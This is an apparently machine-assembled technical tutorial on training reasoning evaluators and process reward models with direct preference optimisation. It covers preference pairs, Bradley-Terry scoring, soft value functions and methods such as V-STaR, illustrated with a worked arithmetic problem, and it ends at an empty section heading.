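# Training evaluators of reasoning with preference pairs: sampled continuations, perturbed traces and direct preference optimisation

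## Reasoning traces, evaluators and preference pairs

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does much better on problems that take several operations if it writes out intermediate steps before the answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a 6-billion-parameter model's success rate on school maths problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give answers directly, without steps. The steps can contain mistakes, and a reasoning evaluator is a model that reads and scores them. One way to build an evaluator is to train a language model on pairs of worked solutions, one better and one worse, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse. The trained model's own probabilities then serve as the score.

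One small problem can illustrate most of the definitions. Mia buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and 2 notebooks at 5 dollars each, and pays with 30 dollars. How much change does she get? A correct solution is 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 5 = 10; 12 + 10 = 22; 30 − 22 = 8. The whole sequence from the problem to the final answer is a trace, and each of the four calculations is a step. The boundaries between steps are partly a convention. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) describe simple rules, such as starting a new step at every sentence or blank line, and warn that these rules give steps of uneven size because models lay out their text differently.

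A prefix is the problem plus the first steps of a trace, such as Mia's problem followed by "12" and "10". The solver is the language model that writes the traces (called the policy in reinforcement learning papers). It normally picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it can finish the same prefix in many ways. A rollout is one completion sampled from a prefix through to a final answer. If 6 out of 8 rollouts from Mia's prefix end at 8 dollars, the estimated chance of success from that prefix is 0.75. An evaluator is any model that scores whole or partial traces.

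### What evaluators are for

The modern line of work starts with the "verifiers" of Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI. They collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, the GSM8K dataset, whose solutions take between two and eight steps. They trained a solver on the written solutions only briefly, so that its samples stayed varied. Then they drew 100 traces from it for every training problem, marked each trace correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict that mark. At test time the solver wrote 100 traces for each new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. Given enough training problems, choosing traces this way helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger, without any change to the solver itself.

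Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that made one prediction at the end of the trace with one that made a prediction after every token. The per-token verifier learned more slowly but ended up better. They described it as a token-level value function, a running estimate of whether the trace will reach a correct answer. Results improved with more samples up to about 400 per problem and then declined. They attributed the decline to wrong traces that the verifier scores highly, since drawing more traces makes it more likely that one of these ranks first. They also found that a large solver with a small verifier beat a small solver with a large verifier, and took this as a hint that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

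The simplest use of an evaluator is still choosing the best of several finished traces. A second use is search, where the solver proposes several next steps, the evaluator scores each resulting prefix, and the solver extends only the promising ones. This is harder for the evaluator because it must judge a trace that has no answer yet. Evaluators can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a solver writes traces and becomes more likely to write those that score well. This worsens the weakness that Cobbe and colleagues saw at 400 samples, because training pushes the solver towards whatever the evaluator overrates. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that step-by-step scores often beat whole-trace scores for selection and search, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where whole-trace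 rewards sometimes win.

The last use is to check reasoning that people cannot check at the required scale. A single run of reinforcement learning produces far more traces than a group of expert annotators could read, and checking even a small number is slow and difficult. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions, which took over 500 hours, or roughly a quarter of an hour per step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics. The annotators only had to find mistakes, but they hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, so the team ended up giving them reference solutions.

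### Kinds of evaluator

An outcome reward model scores a finished trace as a whole. For Mia's problem, it should give a high score to a trace that ends in 8 and a low score to one that ends in 18, but the low score doesn't show where the trace went wrong. A process reward model gives a score after each step. On a trace with a bad third step, it might return 0.97, 0.96 and 0.05. Training it requires a label for every step, and people are slow to produce them. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, describe the usual substitute for human labels, which is to run a fixed number of rollouts from the step and label the step correct if any of them reaches the right answer.

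Another kind of evaluator, called a judge or critic, is a language model that reads the trace and writes a critique, from which a program extracts the verdict. Many judges are general-purpose models that are prompted for the task without special training. They cost more to run than process reward models, but the best of them score much higher on difficult material. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used several recent models to mark the faulty steps in the Hard2Verify solutions. On a 0-to-100 measure that balances catching bad steps against passing good ones, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. The strongest process reward models in the original Hard2Verify evaluation scored between about 35 and 60.

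The following sections cover the remaining kind, which Lee and Hockenmaier call "LLM-as-value-function". It is a language model trained with DPO to tell good traces from bad. Its score for a trace is how much more probable the trace is under the trained model than under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. This kind of evaluator needs no extra output layer and no written critique. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that such a model can still write traces, unlike an ordinary process reward model, but that scoring takes twice as much computation because both the trained model and the reference model have to read the trace.

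### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is two traces for the same problem, with the better one labelled the winner and the other the loser. Mia's correct trace can be the winner in two quite different pairs.

For the first, the solver starts again from the prefix that contains 12 and 10, but leaves out the notebooks, writes 30 − 12 = 18 and answers 18. The winner and loser form a shared-prefix pair, meaning that they are identical up to the branching point and the solver sampled them separately after it. For the second, a person or a program takes the correct trace and inserts a mistake at the third step, 12 + 10 = 24. This loser is a perturbed trace, and its error is one that someone chose and put at a known place, rather than one the solver made. If the last step uses the wrong total, the change comes out as 6.

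To train on pairs one needs a rule that connects scores to preferences, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If the winner has score r_w and the loser has score r_l, then

P(winner preferred) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an evaluator gives Mia's correct trace a score of 2.0 and the trace that answers 18 a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model assigns the correct trace an 82% probability of being preferred. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 18%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0.20 in the first case and 1.70 in the second. A pair that the evaluator ranks wrongly therefore influences training much more than one it ranks correctly.

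The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. As Liu and colleagues note, the objective constrains relative rewards and does not need absolute ones. A score of 2.0 on Mia's problem therefore need not mean the same thing as a score of 2.0 on a geometry problem, since the training data contains no comparisons between them. This matters when a test applies one cut-off to traces from different problems, but not when the task is to choose among traces for one problem.

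The usual argument for preference pairs is that they are easier to obtain than scores. Scoring a half-finished proof from 0 to 10 requires a scale that several raters use in the same way, whereas raters can judge which of two attempts is better without one. This argument is weaker in mathematics than in, say, essay writing, because a known final answer already provides an absolute label that is easy to obtain, and Cobbe and colleagues needed no other label. Pairs have a clearer advantage when the order is known but the size of the difference is not. For example, anyone who changes 22 to 24 in a correct trace knows that the result is worse without having to decide by how much.

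Pairs also lose information. A label of "better" means only that the winner beats the loser, so the winner may still be poor. If the final answer determines which is the winner, a problem that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong yields no pairs.

The same pairs can train a solver as well as an evaluator. Much of the literature on DPO and reasoning reports how many problems the trained model solves. Such a result shows that the pairs carried useful information, but only a direct test of the model's probabilities can show whether they rank other traces correctly.

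### Two tests of an evaluator

Best-of-N accuracy is the oldest such test. A fixed solver writes N traces for each problem, the evaluator picks the one with the highest score, and accuracy is the share of problems where the chosen trace has the right answer. A process reward model must first combine its step scores into one number, commonly the last score, the lowest, or the product of all of them. The result depends heavily on the solver. If a solver gets a problem right in 30% of independent samples, the probability that at least one of 8 samples is correct is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. On such problems, a perfect evaluator would score 94% and a random choice would score 30%. A best-of-N figure is therefore hard to interpret without those two reference points, and a fair comparison also includes majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer and uses no evaluator.

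The test also misses mistakes in the reasoning when the final answer is correct, because it checks only that answer. A trace that computes 12 + 10 = 24 and then 30 − 24 = 8 contains two mistakes but still gets Mia's change right, so it receives full credit. Such traces are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in 51.8% of traces with correct final answers for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K.

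They built ProcessBench to test the steps directly. It contains 3,400 traces that twelve open models wrote for problems from GSM8K and three harder sets. The evaluator has to give the position of the first wrong step, counting from zero, or −1 if every step is correct. For Mia's correct trace the right output is −1, and for both losers it is 2. The evaluator only has to find the first error because it is unclear whether the steps after it count as wrong. For example, 30 − 24 = 6 is correct subtraction, but it starts from a wrong total. Three experts labelled each trace, with up to two more if they disagreed, and the team discarded a trace if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of the traces, which may well include some of the hardest cases.

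The main metric Zheng and colleagues report is an F1 score, calculated from two accuracies instead of the usual precision and recall. The first, a, is the accuracy on traces that contain an error, where only the exact position counts, and the second, b, is the accuracy on traces that contain none. The F1 is their harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), so an evaluator that approved every trace would score zero. One of the models they prompted as a judge, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, passed 100% of the correct GSM8K traces and located the error in 15.5% of the faulty ones. Its F1 is 26.8, whereas the ordinary average of the two accuracies is 57.8.

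An evaluator that outputs numbers needs a cut-off for this test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats its scores as probabilities and marks the first step below 0.5 as the error. For models with scores on an arbitrary scale, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and kept it for the harder sets. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also tunes on GSM8K, and considers a rule based on the change in score between consecutive steps. Evaluators trained on pairs depend on these choices more than most, because scores under the Bradley–Terry formula have no natural zero.

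Most process reward models score a step from the prefix alone. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, argue that this penalises detours, exploratory steps that look wrong until later steps use them. In their analysis, giving the evaluator the rest of the trace cut the share of cases in which it attributed the error to the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. This can be done with finished traces, but a search would have to complete every candidate before scoring it.

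ProcessBench is also dated. Its traces come from 2024 models and are short by current standards, so Wang and colleagues left it out of their evaluation. Pandit and colleagues tested evaluators on the same task, finding the first error, using solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model with an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored 37.3 on these solutions. The weaker evaluators in that study failed mostly by marking nearly every step as correct.

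## How direct preference optimisation makes a language model a value function

The Bradley–Terry model requires a score for each trace, and DPO derives it from the probabilities that the language model already computes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to train models that write text, and tested it on film reviews, summaries of forum posts and dialogue. The method can also be used for evaluators because its algebra extends to unfinished traces. This extension is mathematically exact under assumptions that reasoning data only partly meet.

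### From a reward to a loss

Suppose that r(x, y) is the reward for trace y on problem x. A solver π that trained on this reward alone would drift towards whatever the reward overrates, so the standard objective in reinforcement learning also charges for moving away from the reference model π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over traces sampled from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same traces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when π gives high probability to traces that are unlikely under π_ref. A larger β penalises divergence from π_ref more heavily. All logarithms are natural.

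Both terms average over the same traces, so they combine into a single average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). To find the best π, define a new model by reweighting the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sum in Z(x) runs over all possible traces, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into the combined average turns the objective into

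β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The optimal solver is therefore the reference model with each trace's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then normalised.

Suppose the reference model solves Mia's problem half the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 1, the multiplier for correct traces is e, or about 2.72, and the optimal solver is right 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the optimal solver is right more than 99.99% of the time.

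Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because there are far too many possible traces. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal solver:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the problem but not on the trace. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same problem, so β log Z(x) appears once with each sign and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing π* with π_θ, the model in training, and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for a winner w and a loser l:

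loss = −log σ( β log(π_θ(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π_θ(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)) )

The quantity β log(π_θ / π_ref) is the implicit reward of a trace, and the difference inside the brackets is the margin. Suppose training has made Mia's correct trace twice as probable as under the reference model, and the trace that answers 18 half as probable. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are about 0.07 and −0.07, so the margin is 0.14 and the model assigns the correct trace only a 53% probability of being preferred. A margin of 1.5, which gives 82%, requires the ratio of the two traces' probabilities to change by a factor of e^15, or about 3.3 million. Spread over 100 tokens, this is a modest factor of 1.16 per token.

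Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of σ(−margin). This weight is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it.

### Scores for unfinished traces

Now let h be a prefix, consisting of problem x and the first few steps of a trace. The probability that the optimal solver writes those steps is the sum of its probabilities for every trace that begins with them. All these traces share the factor π_ref(steps|x), so it comes out of the sum:

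π*(steps|x) = π_ref(steps|x) · E_ref[exp(r/β) | h] / Z(x)

E_ref[… | h] is the average over rollouts that the reference model samples from h. Z(x) is the same average taken from the bare problem. Dividing by π_ref(steps|x), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log(π*(steps|x) / π_ref(steps|x)) = V(h) − V(x), where V(h) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | h]

The left-hand side is the implicit reward of the prefix, calculated as it is for a whole trace. The right-hand side depends on how the trace could continue after the prefix. V is a value function because it summarises the rewards expected when the reference model continues from the prefix. Researchers call it "soft" because it averages exponentials of the rewards rather than the rewards themselves. A finished trace has no continuations to average over, so V equals its reward.

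The log-ratio is attractive because it needs no rollouts or step labels, while estimating a prefix's value directly takes a lot of computation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, give the example of a ten-step trace with eight rollouts from each step, which requires 80 extra traces for one problem. They call an evaluator that uses the log-ratio instead an implicit process reward model, and point out that training one doesn't require DPO. Any loss that uses the log-ratio as the score of a whole trace works, including ordinary classification of single traces as correct or incorrect, which needs no pairs.

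In their proof, Yuan and colleagues take r to be the model's own implicit reward, and with that choice the formula holds for any two language models, trained or not. This is because averaging π_θ / π_ref over the reference model's rollouts adds up the probabilities that π_θ gives to the possible endings. The formula therefore guarantees only that a model's prefix scores are consistent with its own whole-trace scores. Any link between the whole-trace scores and correctness has to come from the training data.

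### The token-level reading

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, reach the same result one token at a time. They treat writing as a series of decisions, in which the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. Q(s, a) is the total future reward from writing token a and continuing optimally, with the price of leaving the reference model included. The optimal solver then satisfies

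π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β), where V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β)

This has the same form as the softmax, the function that language models use to turn their raw outputs into token probabilities. The raw outputs of a language model are thus the Q-values of an optimal solver for some reward, and the paper proves that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. Combining the definition with the rule that links the value of one state to the next gives

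β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the text with the new token added. When the reward arrives only at the end of the trace, the log-ratio of every earlier token is the change in value that comes with that token. Adding up the tokens of a prefix cancels all the intermediate values and leaves V(h) − V(x), as before.

Even an untrained model is optimal for some reward, though probably not one that anybody would want. The theory shows that DPO can represent any token-level reward, provided that the two members of each pair start from the same text and both run to the end. Whether training finds a useful reward is an empirical question, and the direct evidence in *From r to Q* is a qualitative demonstration. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a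 job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. Both changes stood out in the token scores, which stayed about the same elsewhere. This is an encouraging test of the model as an evaluator, but it covers summaries rather than reasoning, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter evaluator on pairs that end after one action, before the task is finished. The evaluator was for agents that shop on a website or search for answers to questions. A tree search tried many courses of action and estimated the value of each step. Each pair compared two actions that followed the same history. The winner was the next action on the best course found, and the loser was a candidate with the lowest estimated value.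 Since the pair ends after one action, DPO in effect treats the search's estimate as the reward for that action. At the optimum, the evaluator's score equals the estimate minus a constant that depends on the history. The constant doesn't change the ranking of candidates at one point, which is how Zhai and colleagues use the scores, but it makes scores from different points hard to compare. With the evaluator, the performance of an agent built on the small model Phi-3-mini rose by 103% on the shopping task and 75% on the question-answering task. The agent's own weights stayed the same, so this gain is evidence about the evaluator.

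### The soft value is not the chance of success

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds from a prefix with probability p, the soft value is

V = β log(1 + p · (e^(1/β) − 1))

| Success rate p | V at β = 1 | V at β = 0.1 | V at β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
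| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are the values before subtracting V(x), which shifts all prefixes of one problem by the same amount. A higher success rate always gives a higher soft value, so the order is right at any β, but the gaps between values depend on β. At β = 1, the soft value stays fairly close to the success rate. At β = 0.05, the setting Yuan and colleagues use, a prefix that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a value of 0.77. For small β and success rates that aren't tiny, V is close to 1 + β log p, so the score of a prefix is close to β log(p_h / p_x). Here p_h and p_x are the success rates from the prefix and from the bare problem, so their ratio is the factor by which the steps so far have changed the chance of success.

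Yuan and colleagues prove a more general version of this pattern. The soft value always lies between the average reward over rollouts and the highest reward any rollout could get, approaching the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. They argue that it should therefore be more accurate than either of the usual rollout labels. The share of correct rollouts, they say, is too low when the solver rarely finds a solution, and a label that counts a step as good if any rollout succeeds is too high. But a number between two flawed estimates needn't be closer to the truth than both. The share of correct rollouts is also an unbiased estimate of how often this particular solver succeeds, whereas the soft value can be far off, as when it is 0.88 for a success rate of 0.1.

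The guarantee that soft values rank prefixes in the same order as average rewards also requires a reward with only two levels. Suppose every completion of one prefix has reward 0.6, while half the completions of another have reward 1 and the rest 0. The first prefix has the higher average reward (0.6 against 0.5), but at β = 0.1 it has the lower soft value (0.6 against 0.93). A trained model's implicit rewards take many different values, so its soft values can reverse the order in this way.

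V averages over completions by the reference model, so it describes that model's success. Another solver might do much better or worse from the same prefix. Yuan and colleagues tested their evaluators on traces from three solvers whose success rates on the same mathematics benchmark were 9.6%, 44.6% and 63.2%. An evaluator gives a prefix the same score whichever solver has to finish it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about reinforcement learning in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. The solver changes as it trains, so they keep updating the evaluator on recent traces.

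Lee and Hockenmaier therefore class such models as evaluators of utility, meaning how likely a solver is to reach the correct answer from a prefix. They distinguish utility from validity, which is whether a step follows correctly from what comes before it. An invalid step barely lowers the soft value if the solver nearly always corrects it two lines later.

### What the argument assumes

Deriving prefix values from rewards assumes that the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that training reaches the optimum, and that the data cover the traces the evaluator will score. Labels taken from final answers violate the first assumption. With a reward of 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the correct trace wins σ(1), or 73%, of comparisons, but if the labelling rule always prefers correct traces, it wins 100%. No finite difference in reward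 produces 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one response always wins, the optimal model gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty for leaving the reference model then no longer restrains the model. With small samples, this can happen even if the true preferences are noisy. If raters would prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent comparisons all favour it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the data then look as if it always wins. Most reasoning pairs occur in the data only once.

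As the reward gap grows, π* approaches the reference model restricted to its correct traces, which keep their relative probabilities. The score of a prefix then approaches β log(p_h / p_x), which is finite whenever success is possible and ranks prefixes correctly, so infinite margins alone wouldn't ruin the prefix scores. But the loss doesn't single out this model. A model that nearly always writes the same correct trace can also bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, as long as the probabilities of wrong traces shrink much faster than those of the other correct ones. Such a model would give low scores to good prefixes that lead to a different solution.

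Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logarithm of the sigmoid with a squared error and so gives the margin a finite target. If two traces with the same outcome count as a tie, the IPO optimum has the form of π* with a reward gap of one half between correct and wrong traces, whatever the success rate. The prefix formula then applies with that gap. But their experiments use small artificial choice problems, which don't show whether IPO trains better evaluators of reasoning. Stopping DPO early also keeps the margins finite, but the scores then depend on when training stopped.

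When pairs end before the answer, it is also unclear what a preference between them measures. It could measure the reward collected within each segment, but then all unfinished traces tie when the only reward comes at the end. It could instead measure regret, which is how far the choices in the segment fall short of the best ones available. Regret fits the token-level formula well, since r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s) compares a choice with what was possible before it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that preferences based on regret identify the underlying reward whether or not they contain noise, so deterministic labels can be enough to identify the reward under at least one model of preference.

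The assumption that training reaches the optimum is hard to check for a network with billions of parameters. The weight σ(−margin) falls to 0.7% at a margin of 5, so pairs the model has already separated contribute almost nothing to further training. The loss is the same whether the model separates them by the faulty step or by some feature of layout that wrong traces tend to share. DPO can also lower the probability of the correct trace, and therefore its reward, as long as the wrong trace's probability falls faster.

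Gao and colleagues identify the main weakness as a mismatch: the model is trained on whole traces but used to score prefixes. The loss constrains the sum of the token log-ratios in a trace but leaves their distribution "weakly identified". If the log-ratios in a wrong trace sum to −0.62, the loss on that trace is the same whether the full −0.62 comes from the faulty step or from the opening sentence. When the two traces in a pair share a prefix, the log-ratios of the shared steps cancel, so the loss doesn't directly constrain those steps.

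This is compatible with the proof that prefix scores follow from whole-trace scores. The right scores for every possible completion of a prefix determine the prefix score, but Yuan and colleagues had only eight traces for each of their 33,000 training problems. That is a lot by the standards of the field, but a tiny fraction of all possible completions. Independently sampled traces soon diverge in wording, so most prefixes past the opening probably occur in only one training trace.

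Gaps in coverage matter more than they would for an ordinary average, because the exponential gives so much weight to high rewards. If success is impossible from a prefix but the evaluator wrongly gives a reward of 1 to one completion in a million, the prefix's soft value at β = 0.05 is 0.31, whereas the plain average is 0.000001. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model on the winners when the pairs come from another model, so that it gives reasonable probability to similar text. This helps with the training pairs but not with traces from a new solver. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO's implicit rewards transfer poorly to unfamiliar prompts and tend to favour responses unlike those in the training data.

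To fix this, Gao and colleagues train the prefix scores directly. They divide each prefix's log-ratio by the prefix's length, pass the result through a sigmoid, and train it to predict whether the whole trace ended correctly. The label is noisy, since a mistake can follow a good prefix, but over many traces it averages out to the success rate from that prefix. They report that the resulting evaluator finds errors more reliably than one trained with DPO on whole traces. It still uses the log-ratio as its score, but training it no longer requires preference pairs.

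### Scoring a trace

When the trained model and the reference model process a trace, each returns the probability of every token given the text before it. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities from the trained model's and multiplying by β gives a score for each token. The running total at the end of a step is the prefix score, and the difference between consecutive prefix scores is the step score. One pass through each model therefore scores every prefix of a trace. For best-of-N selection, Yuan and colleagues use the lowest step score as the score of the whole trace.

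Here are the step scores that a perfectly trained evaluator would give to the wrong solution of Mia's problem, with assumed success rates for the reference model:

| Latest step | Success rate afterwards | Step score at β = 1 | Step score at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem alone | 0.50 | | |
| 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 5 = 10 | 0.75 | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| 30 − 12 = 18 | 0.10 | −0.67 | −0.20 |
| Answer: 18 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.77 |

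At β = 1, the largest drop in value comes at the step that leaves out the notebooks. At β = 0.1, it comes at the final answer, because the faulty step leaves a one-in-ten chance of recovery, which still has a value of 0.77. That value is lost only when recovery becomes impossible. Anyone who looked for the error at the lowest step score would pick the wrong line at this β, and better training wouldn't help, because these values follow from the formula. The problem is milder when choosing among finished traces, since the drop lowers the trace's score wherever it occurs.

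Unlike Bradley–Terry scores in general, the log-ratio has a natural zero. A problem with no steps written yet always scores 0, so a positive score means the steps so far are better than starting afresh. Scores on different problems still aren't comparable. At β = 1, a correct trace scores 0.07 on a problem the reference model solves 90% of the time and 0.84 on one it solves 10% of the time.

It is tempting to save the second pass and rank traces by their probability under the trained model alone. By the prefix formula, this amounts to a different score:

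β log π*(steps|x) = V(h) − V(x) + β log π_ref(steps|x)

The last term favours traces that the reference model is likely to write, and it usually penalises long ones. Suppose a correct trace has 100 tokens, and its unusual wording makes each one about 1.5 times less probable than the tokens of a wrong trace. At β = 0.1, this lowers the correct trace's score by about 4 points, while being correct raises it by only 1.

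Plain probability is the right quantity when the task is instead to search for the text that best trades off reward against closeness to the reference model. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts at once. Keeping five partial texts instead of one raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse. The experiment tested the trained model only as a writer of summaries. The paper also describes V-STaR as a form of the same search. V-STaR samples traces from a solver and ranks them by their likelihood under a DPO-trained verifier.

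Yuan and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy in best-of-N selection when they left out the reference model and built the evaluator from Llama-3.1-Instruct, which had already gone through preference training. They add that the second pass is a small part of the total compute when the solver is much larger than the evaluator. The algebra does not guarantee that dropping the reference term will be harmless with another starting model or solver, so it is worth checking on a sample of traces first.

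## What makes one trace the winner

The DPO loss takes the order of each pair as given, so an evaluator learns whatever distinction the labelling rule makes. The winner may be the trace that ends in the correct answer, the trace whose steps are valid, or the prefix from which a solver is more likely to succeed. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that work on process reward models rarely separates validity from utility, and that researchers routinely train on one and test on the other.

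In Mia's problem, a solver can get the correct answer by adding the price of one pen to the price of one notebook, 3 + 5 = 8, and giving the sum as the change. The addition is correct but has nothing to do with the question. This trace ties with the proper four-step solution if traces are ranked only by their answers, but loses to it if they are ranked by validity.

Both steps in the prefix "4 × 3 = 12; 30 − 12 = 18" are valid, since Mia does have 18 dollars left after paying for the pens. But a weak solver might tend to stop there and answer 18, so that only 1 of its 8 rollouts succeeds, while a stronger solver subtracts 10 for the notebooks and succeeds every time. The prefix would then have a utility of 0.125 for the weak solver and 1 for the stronger one, although its validity is the same for both. The invalid prefix "3 + 5 = 8 dollars left" might well have a higher utility for the weak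 solver, which only has to repeat the 8. If so, the winner of a pair made of these two prefixes would depend on whether they are ranked by validity or by their utility for the weak solver.

Once a trace is finished, no further steps can change its answer, so its utility is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Labels for answer correctness are therefore also labels for utility at the end of the trace. This is why DPO on these labels produces an evaluator of utility, even without rollouts.

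### Pairs from final answers

The simplest way to build pairs is to sample whole solutions and sort them by their answers. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, did this in a loop that improves the solver and collects data for the evaluator, which they call a verifier:

1. Train a solver on the dataset's own written solutions.
2. Sample 16 solutions to each training problem. Mark each one by its final answer or, if it is a program, by running test cases.
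3. Add the correct solutions to the solver's training data, and add all the solutions to the verifier's.
4. Train a new solver from the original pretrained model on the enlarged data, and return to step 2.

After three rounds, they paired correct with incorrect solutions to the same problem and trained the verifier on these pairs with DPO. The model from step 1 was both the verifier's starting point and its reference model. If 10 of 16 solutions to Mia's problem are correct, there are 10 × 6 = 60 pairs. A problem with 15 correct solutions has only 15 pairs, so keeping every pair gives most weight to problems that the solver gets right about half the time. The 60 pairs also contain only 16 different traces, so they hold less information than 60 independent pairs would. Repeating the loop helps because later solvers make mistakes that are harder to spot.

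The experiments used LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training problems came from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. For each test problem, the solver wrote 128 candidates, and the verifier ranked them by their plain probability, without dividing by the reference model's. Hosseini and colleagues then calculated best-of-64 accuracy without drawing repeated random subsets. With N candidates in order of score, numbered from 0, candidate i comes top of a random subset of k if the subset contains it and the other k − 1 members all rank below it. This gives

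Best-of-k = Σ_i α_i · C(N − i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

where α_i is 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 otherwise, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For example, if four candidates rank as right, wrong, right, wrong, the best-of-2 accuracy is (3 + 1)/6, or 67%.

V-STaR beat earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in maths and by 4 to 12 in programming. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter system outperformed a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 prompted with eight examples. These results measure the solver and evaluator together. V-STaR also chose each answer from 64 candidates, whereas some of the earlier methods had no evaluator and gave one answer per problem.

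The comparison with a conventional verifier isolates the evaluator better. On the same training data, Hosseini and colleagues trained a verifier in the style of Cobbe and colleagues, which learns to classify single solutions as correct or incorrect. On GSM8K, this conventional verifier could not make good use of more than 4 candidates, and on MBPP it fell behind the DPO verifier when there were more than 16. Both verifiers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so the result may not hold when training updates the whole model.

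Preference pairs that improve a model's ranking of solutions can also make it worse at writing them. Within 2,000 training updates, the verifier's best-of-64 accuracy had risen substantially, but its own ability to solve problems had got worse.

V-STaR's scores are now mainly of historical interest. By early 2025, a 7-billion-parameter maths model had reached 96.7% on GSM8K by majority vote over eight samples (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). V-STaR's method of building pairs is still a useful baseline, but its tests have the same weakness as its labels, so a verifier that favoured traces like "3 + 5 = 8" would score no lower on them.

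### Flawed traces with correct answers

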